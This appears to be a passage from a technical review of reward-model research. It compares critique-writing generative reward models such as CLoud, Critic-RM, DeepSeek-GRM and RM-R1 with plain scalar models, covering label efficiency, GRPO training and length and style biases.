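The middle step, in which the model replaces the teacher's critiques with its own, improves accuracy even though the teacher's critiques are probably better. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the teacher's critiques instead, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 points for the 70B model.

The likely reason is that the finished model has to score new answers without the teacher's critiques. If the teacher's critiques flag nearly every wrong date, the scoring layer can learn to treat a date as correct unless the critique flags it. If the small model misses half of the wrong dates, this rule will fail once the small model writes the critiques. A scoring layer trained on the small model's critiques can learn how far to rely on them.

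Training on the teacher's critiques would have left the 8B model about one point worse than the plain reward model, because the loss of 5.60 points is larger than the original gain of 4.65. The 70B model would have kept about 2.8 points of its gain, perhaps because its critiques were closer to the teacher's. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same critic in training and testing.

### How much does the score depend on the critique?

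A language model can write a different critique each time it reads the same answer, so Ankner and colleagues scored each answer up to 16 times, with a new critique each time, and averaged the scores. Accuracy rose only on Reasoning, by up to 0.70 points for the 8B model (roughly ten of the 1,431 pairs) and 0.49 for the 70B model. Within Reasoning, accuracy improved steadily only on problems with solutions of one or two sentences. On problems with longer solutions, it started to fall after eight critiques.

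In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt CLoud at DeepSeek and found a similarly small effect. Averaging over eight critiques raised its overall accuracy on several benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.8%. They attributed the small gain to the scores, which barely changed even when the critiques changed a lot.

A randomly chosen example in Ankner and colleagues' appendix also suggests that the score can be fairly independent of the critique. The task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The equation *x* = 2/*x* − 1 has the solutions 1 and −2, so the correct answer is −2. One of the two answers being scored was −1. In their critiques, the 70B model described −1 as correct and the 8B model described it as the only valid solution. Both models still gave the wrong answer a lower score than the right one (0.0046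 against 0.0193 for the 70B model, and −0.0149 against 0.0027 for the 8B model).

The scoring layer can do this because it receives the answer as well as the critique. Learning to write critiques may improve how the network represents an answer, even when the critique it writes is mistaken. Ankner and colleagues don't report testing how the finished model scores answers without a critique, so the size of this effect is unknown.

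Later versions of CLoud also showed much smaller gains over plain reward models. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it scored 87.6% on RewardBench, against 86.4% for a plain reward model trained on the same pairs. In the DeepSeek study, which used Gemma-2-27B, the figures were 82.0% and 81.7%. Across all the benchmarks in that study, CLoud averaged 68.7% and the plain model 68.6%. It scored 5.5 points higher than the plain model on RMB but 4.3 points lower on a test of answers that can be checked for correctness.

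Both teams rebuilt CLoud as a baseline for their own methods, and they may have tuned it less carefully than its creators did. The starting model could also matter, since Ankner and colleagues used base models, whereas Yu and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions. Ye and colleagues had likewise found large gains for base models and almost none for a preference-tuned one.

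### Critic-RM: critiques without a teacher

CLoud needs a teacher that writes better critiques than the model being trained. A company training the most capable model available has no such teacher. Yu and colleagues therefore used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both as the critic and as the starting point for the reward model.

They treat the critique as a latent variable, which is something the data don't record but which the model assumes lies between the things they do record. Here it lies between the answers and the annotator's choice. For example, suppose the annotator rejected the short answer about the treaty because its date was wrong. The critic writes "the date is wrong" about this answer 70% of the time and "clear and to the point" the other 30%. The reward model agrees with the annotator with a probability of 0.9 after the first comment and 0.4 after the second. Its overall probability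 of agreeing is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

Training can raise this probability by improving the scores that follow each comment, or by making the useful comment more common. If the critic wrote that comment 90% of the time, the probability would rise to 0.85 even if the scoring stayed the same.

A critic can write far too many different critiques to add up in this way, so Yu and colleagues work with a sample and an approximation. The approximation splits the training objective into a ranking loss, which improves the scores, and a critique loss, which brings the model's critiques closer to ideal ones. Nobody has a set of ideal critiques, so the researchers substitute a selection of the model's own, and the critique loss then amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on that selection. The two losses follow from the mathematics, but the result depends on how well the researchers select the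 critiques.

### Selecting critiques with the preference label

The critic writes ten critiques of each answer and ends each one with a mark from 1 to 10. Its instructions vary by subject, and for mathematics, for example, it must solve the problem itself before judging the answer. It doesn't see the preference label. The researchers average the ten marks for each answer and keep a pair of answers only if the one labelled as preferred has the higher average. They use the marks only for this selection, and the finished reward model produces its own score.

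Suppose an annotator preferred the long answer with the right date to the short answer with the wrong one. For simplicity, each answer has four critiques instead of ten. The long answer's scores are 8, 7, 9 and 6, an average of 7.5, and the short answer's are 5, 7, 4 and 6, an average of 5.5. The preferred answer has the higher average, so the pair and all eight critiques stay in the training set. If the short answer had averaged 8, the researchers would have removed the whole pair.

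The critique that gave the short answer 4 might fault it only for being one line long and not mention the date. The one that gave it 7 might call the wrong date correct. Both would pass, because the filter compares average marks and ignores the text. A reward model trained on the first critique would learn to score short answers lower, though critiques are supposed to counteract reliance on such superficial features. Agreement is also a weak test, since a critic that assigned marks at random would agree with the label on about half of all pairs.

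Yu and colleagues then try to remove poor critiques, and they tested two versions of this step. In the summarising version, the model reads all the critiques of an answer and writes new ones that keep the main points and leave out errors and trivial complaints. In the ranking version, it scores each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep the best two. Either version could remove the critique that calls the wrong date correct. But the model is judging its own critiques, so a mistake it can't recognise will probably remain.

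An example in the 2024 preprint shows the finished model making a mistake of this kind. The task is to write a function that finds the least common multiple of two integers. The function in the rejected answer, as printed, would loop forever. Critic-RM's critique describes it as accurate and lists inefficiency as its only fault. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, scoring the working function 0.92 and the other 0.27, so a filter that compares scores with labels would accept this critique.

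The filter can also remove good labels. When the marks contradict the annotator, the annotator may have been careless or may have noticed something the critic missed. In the second case, the label is especially valuable because it contains information the model lacks, but the filter discards it along with the mistakes. Yu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the filter removed. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a study of reward models for images, about 72% of the explanations passed a comparable check, even though the model that wrote them was given the recorded preference.

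Giving the critic the label in advance would save more pairs, but the critic can then justify the known verdict without checking the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried this for examples their model otherwise got wrong and found that the critiques sometimes relied on shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. *GRAM-R²* (2025) also starts from the label. It trains a separate model to explain existing preferences, which takes less annotated data than learning the preferences themselves, and uses the explanations to train a reward model.

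Other researchers evaluate the text of the critique. *ConsistRM* (2026) generates several critiques for the same input and rewards those that are most similar in meaning. This can remove isolated errors but would favour errors the model makes every time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead uses human-written critiques to train a model that judges the quality of generated ones.

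### From writing critiques to scoring answers

The two losses call for different amounts of training. Critique-writing improves with repeated practice on varied examples, while reward models often overfit after more than one pass through the data. Yu and colleagues therefore change the balance as training proceeds. If *C* is the critique loss and *R* is the ranking loss, then

loss = λ*C* + (1 − λ)*R*.

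Training takes two passes. The critique loss has weight λ, and the ranking loss has weight 1 − λ. During the first pass, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and the ranking loss's weight rises from 0 to 0.9. The model therefore learns to score from the preference labels only in the second pass, with the most weight near the end.

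Accuracy fell when the researchers kept λ constant or reversed the order. It also fell when they left out the summarising or ranking step, or the filter, whose removal hurt Chat Hard in particular. Two passes worked better than one, but a third gave no further improvement.

The result for the filter is harder to interpret than the others because the filter changes the labels as well as the critiques. According to the preprint, though not the published version, removing the noisy pairs also improved the plain reward model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cleaner labels, which a developer could get by filtering pairs, without training on critiques. Yu and colleagues state that the plain model in their main comparison used the same pairs as Critic-RM, but they don't say whether those pairs had been filtered.

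### How large are Critic-RM's gains?

The Critic-RM abstract reports an improvement of 3.7% to 7.3% over plain reward models and language-model judges. These percentages are relative, and the range combines two comparisons. On RewardBench, the plain reward model scored 86.4%, the summarising version of Critic-RM 89.6% and the ranking version 90.5%. These are gains of 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points, or 3.7% and 4.7% in relative terms. The upper end of the range comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which scored 84.1% when it judged the answers directly. CLoud's figures of 4.65 and 5.84 are percentage points, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the Critic-RM abstract.

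Most of the gain came from Safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.5% with summarising and 94.1% with ranking. This added about 2.7 and 2.6 points to the average, respectively. Reasoning improved by 0.9 points with summarising and 2.6 with ranking, and Chat Hard by 2.5 and 5.1. Accuracy on Chat fell slightly.

The critic's instructions may explain part of this pattern. For safety questions, the instructions used in both training and testing include the rule that a good answer refuses a dangerous request but not a harmless one. RewardBench's Safety section tests almost exactly this rule. The plain reward model has to infer the rule from its labels, while Critic-RM has it in its instructions. A developer could use such instructions in practice, but would first have to identify which prompts raise a safety question.

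Averaging over 32 critiques raised the two versions to 90.5% and 91.0%. As with CLoud, Reasoning improved, here by 2.7 and 1.0 points.

Yu and colleagues also used three test sets that differ from the training data. CrossEval contains 1,181 pairs on tasks such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, and some tasks combine two of these skills. QA Feedback contains answers to open questions, and SHP's preferences come from Reddit votes.

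| Reward model or judge | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CLoud, rebuilt by Yu and colleagues | 72.0% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 73.0% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 74.7% | 60.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge | 71.8% | 59.2% | 63.3% |

Critic-RM beat the plain model on all three, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. Sampling error on each score is about one point, so the smallest gains could be chance. The last row shows Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Critic-RM's starting model, before any reward-model training. It beat the plain reward model on CrossEval and QA Feedback, so training on preference pairs appears to have reduced the model's existing ability to judge answers. On SHP, where ordinary forum users made the choices, the plain reward model did better than the starting model.

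The researchers also checked whether Critic-RM relied on the difference in format between correct and wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics questions. When they removed that difference, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost only 0.7 and 0.4 points. However, the plain model's loss is only about 15 pairs.

Training also made the critiques better at identifying wrong answers. On CriticBench, a collection of answers to reasoning problems, the F1 score rose from 80.8 for the starting model to 88.3 with summarising and 87.9 with ranking. Like the filter, this score depends on whether the critique reaches the right verdict, so it can miss faulty reasoning.

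### Does a tenth of the labels suffice?

In the experiment most relevant to human annotation, Yu and colleagues compared the methods by training each model on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the pairs. They included their own version of Ye and colleagues' method. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of pairs | Plain | Ye and colleagues' method | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
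|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 100% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.5% |

Both versions of Critic-RM, trained on 10% of the pairs, beat the plain model trained on all of them, which is a label equivalence of more than ten. CLoud trained on 10% matches the plain model trained on 50%, a label equivalence of five.

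The column for Ye and colleagues' method is the closest thing to a replication of their claim with stronger models. With 10% of the data, the method almost equals the plain model with 100%, a label equivalence of about ten. This is well below the 40 for GPT-4 Turbo's critiques but close to the 12 to 18 that Ye and colleagues found for other critics. Yu and colleagues don't name the critic they used for this baseline, so it is unclear which figure is the fairest comparison. The method's lead over the plain model shrank from 4.8 points with 10% of the data to 0.9 with 100%. Ye and colleagues saw the same convergence with Command R+'s critiques.

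The ratio for Critic-RM depends heavily on Safety, as the results for the separate parts show.

| Reward model or judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10% of pairs | 98.4% | 70.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% |
| Plain, all pairs | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| Critic-RM, summarising, 10% of pairs | 96.1% | 77.0% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge, no reward-model training | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |

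Excluding Safety, Critic-RM averages 86.6% with a tenth of the data, slightly less than the plain model's 86.9% with all of it. The plain model averages 84.3% with 30% of the pairs and 87.1% with 50%. Critic-RM with 10% of the pairs therefore does about as well as the plain model with 46%, a label equivalence between four and five. That would still be a considerable saving, but the label equivalence is less than half of what the overall average suggests.

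Human labels also account for only part of the saving. The training set combines public datasets, mainly of human preferences, with pairs the researchers generated themselves. For mathematics, they labelled solutions automatically by checking the final result. They don't report the total number of pairs or how many had human labels, so readers can't work out how many human choices the 90% represents.

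The last row of the table also suggests a different explanation for the plain model's poor results on small datasets. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averages 84.0% when it chooses between two answers. A plain reward model built from the same language model needed more than 30% of the training pairs to match that, because its new scoring layer starts untrained and has to learn from labels which answers are good. Critic-RM can use the original model's judgement through the critiques, so some of the labels it saves are ones a plain reward model needs to recover an ability the language model already had. *RationalRewards* used 80,000 preference pairs, 10 to 20 times fewer than comparable image reward models, and similarly attributes the saving to knowledge already in its teacher model.

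Training on labelled pairs still improved accuracy over the starting model. With a tenth of the pairs, Critic-RM's summarising version scored 3.7 points above the untrained judge, and the remaining nine tenths added another 1.9 points. The ranking version gained 3.0 points from the same nine tenths, so a developer who wanted the most accurate reward model would still have had reason to collect them.

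## Can critique-writing be trained from preference labels alone?

To train Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues compared the model's critiques with the preference labels once, then trained the model to imitate the critiques that agreed with them. Reinforcement learning repeats this comparison throughout training. If a generative reward model's verdict matches the label, training makes the whole text, including the critique, more likely; if not, training makes it less likely. The developer needs a label for every pair of responses but no examples of good critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning of this kind as the mainstream way to train generative reward models.

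Two systems from 2025, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, show that preference labels alone can teach a language model to write critiques that improve its verdicts. They provide weaker evidence for choosing such a model over a scalar reward model trained on the same labels, because the scalar model does better on several kinds of task.

### One training step with numbers

Both systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of the PPO algorithm that Meta used for Llama 2. The reward model now takes the place of the policy, and the preference label determines its reward. For each pair the model writes a group of assessments, each made up of a critique and a verdict, and GRPO compares every assessment with the group's average. If *r* is the reward of one assessment, *m* the mean reward of the group and *s* its standard deviation, then

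advantage = (*r* − *m*) / *s*.

Suppose the model assesses the treaty pair four times. The human annotator preferred the long answer, so a verdict for the long answer earns 1 and a verdict for the short answer earns 0.

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short answer's date is wrong | Long answer | 1 | +0.58 |
| The long answer gives the right date and explains it | Long answer | 1 | +0.58 |
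| The long answer is more detailed | Long answer | 1 | +0.58 |
| The short answer is clear and to the point | Short answer | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training raises the probability of the words in the first three assessments and lowers that of the words in the fourth, which has three times the weight of each of the others. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the change small. The third critique mentions only length but gets the same reward as the first, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

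A correct verdict gets a larger advantage when fewer of the verdicts are correct. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58 each. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

When all four verdicts are right, the mean is 1, every difference from it is zero, and the pair teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all four are wrong, which is why Li and colleagues gave their model another attempt at such pairs. If each verdict has the same probability *p* of being right, the chance that a group of *n* assessments teaches nothing is

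*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that is right 90% of the time will be right every time in 66% of groups of four and 48% of groups of seven. A model that already judges most pairs correctly will therefore learn little from additional labels on easy pairs.

### DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built their main model, DeepSeek-GRM, from Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google. DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles for judging answers to the prompt. For the treaty question, it might write that the date must be correct and that the answer should be direct. It then writes a critique based on the principles and gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Because it marks each answer separately, it can judge one answer, a pair or a longer list.

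The idea came from an experiment on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with GPT-4o's principles after the researchers filtered out those that led to wrong verdicts. GPT-4o scored about 76% with or without its own principles and 77.8% with the filtered ones. The filter used the test's correct answers, which wouldn't be available in practice, but the higher scores suggest that a model could judge better if it learned which principles to write.

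Training has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, assessed each training item three times. The researchers discarded assessments with wrong verdicts and items on which all three attempts were right. They fine-tuned Gemma on 186,000 assessments, comprising the remaining ones and some from a hinted variant, and on 1.07 million general instruction examples. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items with groups of four assessments. The researchers again removed easy items, this time those that a smaller model judged correctly all three times. They also needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the model's judgement collapsed on some kinds of prompt when the penalty was weak.

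The first stage relies on critiques from another model, so the full method uses more than labels. To see how much those critiques matter, Liu and colleagues trained versions without them and averaged the results over four test sets. A version trained only on the general instruction data scored 66.1%. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 68.7%, almost the same as the 68.8% from training on the 186,000 assessments without reinforcement learning. The two stages together reached 69.9%, so labels alone gave 2.6 of the 3.8 points gained. Leaving out the principles lowered the finished model's score by 2.4 points.

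Some of the most useful labels required no human annotation. For competition problems from the MATH dataset, the researchers made pairs by automatically checking each solution's final answer. When they removed all MATH data, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, although Chat Hard has no mathematics section, and its RewardBench average fell from 86.0% to 83.0%. Training on problems with checkable answers seems to improve judgement on other tasks, which would reduce the need for human labels more directly than better critiques would.

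### RM-R1 writes a rubric or solves the problem

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each model first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, explains the weights and compares the answers against the rubric, quoting from both. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its own solution before choosing one.

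Training again starts with supplied critiques. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote assessments for about 8,700 pairs and got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 wrote new assessments using the faulty ones and the correct verdicts. Qwen learned to imitate the resulting assessments and was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 64,000 further pairs, in groups of seven. The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter model performed on RewardBench with and without parts of this method.

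| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 89.5% |
| The same, with instructions to write a rubric | 90.1% |
| The same, with separate instructions for chat and reasoning | 90.8% |
| Supplied critiques first, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since 5.0 of the 5.6 points came without any supplied critique and the other 0.6 is about the size of the sampling error. Better instructions contributed 1.3 points, so a developer who can't get good critiques can make up part of the difference by describing the task more carefully.

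Supplied critiques did make training steadier. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model without them, its average reward dropped sharply towards the end. They also argue that smaller models rarely discover good rubrics for chat tasks by trial and error. In their example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one answer lists eleven while the other explains seven. The model trained without supplied critiques judged the answers on relevance, coverage and clarity, and preferred the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and rejected that list for including symptoms it considered untypical, such as vision loss. Vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease, so part of RM-R1's critique is doubtful even if its verdict is right.

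The researchers also explain why imitation should not be the only stage. Suppose that "longer is better" gives the wrong verdict in 20% of all cases but in only 5% of those that survive filtering. A model that imitates the filtered examples can gain at most 5 percentage points in accuracy by abandoning the rule. Reinforcement learning also trains it on the cases that the filter removed, so abandoning the rule gains 20 points. The argument assumes that filtering removes a larger share of the cases in which the shortcut fails than of those in which it works.

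Developers still supply critiques where they can. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to list the differences between two answers, write a rubric without seeing the answers, apply it and reach a verdict. It discards any assessment that contradicts the preference label or contains a quotation that doesn't appear in the answers. The quotation check needs no label and catches invented quotations even when the verdict is correct.

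### Who made the labels?

Many of the preference labels in RM-R1's roughly 72,000 training pairs don't record anyone's preference. The human-labelled HelpSteer2 dataset contributed 7,221 pairs, or 10%. Another 8,000 came from Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers had a language model insert bugs into working programs, so the original is better by construction. A further 10,000 match a correct step in a mathematical solution with a faulty one. DeepSeek-GRM's sources also mix human and machine labels. They include HelpSteer2-Preference and UltraFeedback, part of which Liu and colleagues relabelled because of its poor quality.

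Labels of this kind can be cheap to collect and still teach a model the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues discarded about 30% of the Skywork collection, their largest source, because every rejected answer in that portion contained a formatting marker that no preferred answer had. A model rewarded only for its verdicts could have scored perfectly on those pairs by looking for the marker, without mentioning it in its critiques.

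*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used no human preference labels. As Wu describes it, a language model creates each training pair by answering a prompt, then writing a slightly different prompt and answering that one. The second answer may be well written, but it is a worse reply to the original prompt, so the researchers know in advance which answer should be labeled better. The model then assesses each pair several times, and the researchers fine-tune it on the correct assessments and repeat the process.

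Chen and colleagues compared a version built from Llama 3.1 70B with the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their version was more accurate on RewardBench (90.0% against 84.0%) and RM-Bench (71.5% against 65.5%), but slightly less accurate on RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness (67.0% against 68.9%). Most of the RewardBench gain came from Chat Hard (85.1% against 70.2%), which includes answers to subtly different instructions, the kind of pair the model was trained on. The method teaches a model to notice when an answer has missed the question, but it can't teach which of two good answers people would prefer, because the training uses no human preferences.

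Later training sets use the same principle for narrower purposes. Code-Preference-Pairs, which both RM-R1 and *RightDiff* use, contains code with deliberately inserted bugs, so no annotator has to label which version is better. Comments that would have revealed the bugs were removed. These datasets supplement human labels for tasks in which someone can deliberately make a good answer worse, which works better for programs than for poems.

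### DeepSeek-GRM and scalar models trained on the same pairs

Preference labels can train a model to write critiques, but they can also train a scalar reward model that writes none. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches, starting both from Gemma-2-27B. The table uses their plain Bradley–Terry model as the scalar model. It includes both parts of the PPE test set: PPE Preference, which contains choices made by members of the public, and PPE Correctness, which contains questions whose answers can be checked.

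| Test | Plain scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE Correctness, all | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| – general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| – mathematics (MATH) | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| – programming (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8% | 50.1% |
| – following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| RMB, pairs testing helpfulness | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| RMB, pairs testing harmlessness | 51.0% | 76.1% |

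The scalar model scores higher on everything except harmlessness. On programming, DeepSeek-GRM does no better than chance. DeepSeek-GRM's large lead on harmlessness is weak evidence about scalar models in general, because this scalar model's score of 51.0% is unusually low. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller scalar model trained on other data, scored 75.9% on the same pairs.

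It is uncertain whether DeepSeek-GRM or the plain model is better overall, because two of Liu and colleagues' tables conflict. The main table gives RewardBench averages of 81.7% for the plain model and 87.1% for PairRM, a scalar model they also trained, which compares two answers directly. The appendix scores for the four parts of RewardBench average 87.1% for the plain model and 81.7% for PairRM, so the two models' results are evidently swapped in one of the tables. If the main table is right, DeepSeek-GRM's average of 69.9% over the four test sets beats the plain model's 68.6%. If the appendix is right, the plain model averages 70.0%, level with DeepSeek-GRM and more than a point above CLoud, which would then have gained nothing from its critiques in this study.

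DeepSeek-GRM can also improve by assessing the same answers repeatedly. With 32 assessments per item, its average rose to 71.0%, and to 72.8% when a second reward model selected which assessments to count. This requires generating 32 times as much text. A scalar model can't improve this way because it gives the same score each time.

Even when each model gives only one assessment, the comparison is uneven because their training differed. They had largely the same preference pairs, but the scalar model apparently had no equivalent of the 1.07 million instruction examples. Removing those examples lowered the first-stage DeepSeek-GRM's score by 5.5 points, more than any other change the researchers tested. A developer with the same labels but without such examples might therefore do better with the scalar model.

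### Writing helps when the model can solve the problem

The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built from a Qwen model that already specialised in reasoning scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 74.1% on its programming pairs. The best earlier models in the comparison scored about 73% and 63%.

Another DeepSeek experiment helps explain the contrast. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to each question, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% on PPE Correctness, and from 50.1% to 86.6% on programming. The model could compare an answer with a correct one but often couldn't find the correct one itself, and writing a critique doesn't remove that difficulty. RM-R1 solves the problem before it judges, but its strongest version was built from a model that had already learned to solve problems from 800,000 examples.

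Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models detect hidden features of correct solutions that a written critique leaves out. These features could be signs of sound reasoning or superficial patterns that happen to accompany it.

Chen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a verdict without written reasoning, but they didn't train a scalar model on RM-R1's data.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
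|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Supplied critiques, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Verdict only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

Adding written reasoning to the same pairs raised scores by only 0.5 points on RewardBench, but by 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The model trained with critiques on about 9,000 pairs had a higher average score than the verdict-only model trained on all 72,000, which gives a label equivalence ratio of more than eight. Nearly all of that lead comes from RMB, where extra labels made the verdict-only model slightly worse. On RewardBench, the extra labels helped more than the critiques did. The critiques came from two much stronger models, so the ratio partly reflects what Qwen learned from them.

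Model size matters too. About three quarters of RM-R1's preference pairs come from the Skywork collection, which was also used to train the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The scalar model averaged about 77% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built from Qwen-2.5-Instruct averaged 74%. The comparison is rough because the two have different starting models and Chen and colleagues flag possible contamination in the scalar model's RewardBench result. RM-R1's average rose to 78% at 14 billion parameters and 81% at 32 billion. Small models may not reason well enough to write critiques that are worth having.

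Other researchers have found an advantage for generative models even at small sizes. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same labels. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but using its verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a school mathematics example in which a generative model that picked the best of 16 solutions reached 93.4%, against about 91.0% for a scalar model with the same starting point.

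A scalar model can also read written reasoning before scoring, as CLoud and Critic-RM do. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the reasoning to make the recorded preferences more probable under the scalar model's scores. In its experiments, a plain scalar model overfitted and did poorly on unfamiliar data, but a scalar model with reasoning beat a generative model, most clearly on reasoning tasks. This suggests that the benefit comes from working through the problem and that the text doesn't need to include a verdict.

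None of these studies compares the two kinds of model using equal computation. Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1 became more accurate as they raised the limit on its assessments from 512 to 8,192 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Some of the advantage over a verdict-only model therefore comes from extra computation. Nobody has shown how well a scalar model would do with the same amount of computation, for example by using a larger model or averaging the scores of several models.

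The evidence on factual checks is mixed. DeepSeek-GRM scored four points below the plain scalar model on general knowledge, but it beat that model by 72.2 to 69.3 on ReaLMistake, which tests whether a model can spot errors in single answers (chance is 50). A critique can help a model notice a mistake it has the knowledge to recognise, but it doesn't supply missing facts.

The evidence for written reasoning is weakest where quality is a matter of taste. In DeepSeek's comparison, the scalar model predicted the public's choices better. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 existing reward models on prompts that call for different styles of answer, and found that generative models did much worse on creative and other writing than on other prompts. Scalar models offered the best balance between accuracy and giving the same verdict when a prompt was reworded. The 24 models had different training data, so the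 result doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A model can check a date or a proof by reasoning, but it still needs people's choices to learn which of two competent poems they prefer.

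## Do critiques stop a reward model from relying on superficial features?

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show what it bases its scores on. For example, the model may prefer a correct proof because of the proof's layout. Ye and colleagues expected critiques to make this less likely because a critique describes whether an answer is correct and how well it fits the request, which gives the model a better basis for its score than length or layout. Their instructions to the critics don't mention length or polish.

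Critiques could also introduce biases of their own. The reward model still receives the whole answer, so it can still use length and layout, and the critique adds further cues, such as a warm or cold tone. If the critic tends to praise long answers, a reward model that learns to rely on that praise will favour them too. There is a hint of this in the paperclip example, where the preferred answer was a short list of uses, but Mixtral's critique included a request for more detail and LLaMA2-70B-Chat's included one for examples and explanations.

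### Plain reward models learn length and style

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained ordinary reward models on three datasets and compared their scores with answer length. The correlation was 0.72 for long answers to general questions (labelled by humans), 0.55 for technical answers (labelled by upvotes) and 0.67 for conversations (labelled by machine). A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line with length. The preferences themselves favoured longer answers much less strongly. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite figures from Singhal and colleagues showing that the longer answer wins only 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets.

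Longer answers can be better because they contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a reward model relies on length. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style separately from content. It writes each correct answer and its wrong counterpart in three styles, then compares every version of one with every version of the other. Of the nine comparisons, style favours the correct answer in three (Easy), the wrong answer in three (Hard), and neither in the three where the styles match (Normal).

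| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Normal accuracy reflects how well a model judges content, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy reflects how much style affects its scores. Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 models, but its Hard accuracy was close to 50%, so an elaborate style affected its scores about as much as correctness did. In one of the researchers' examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

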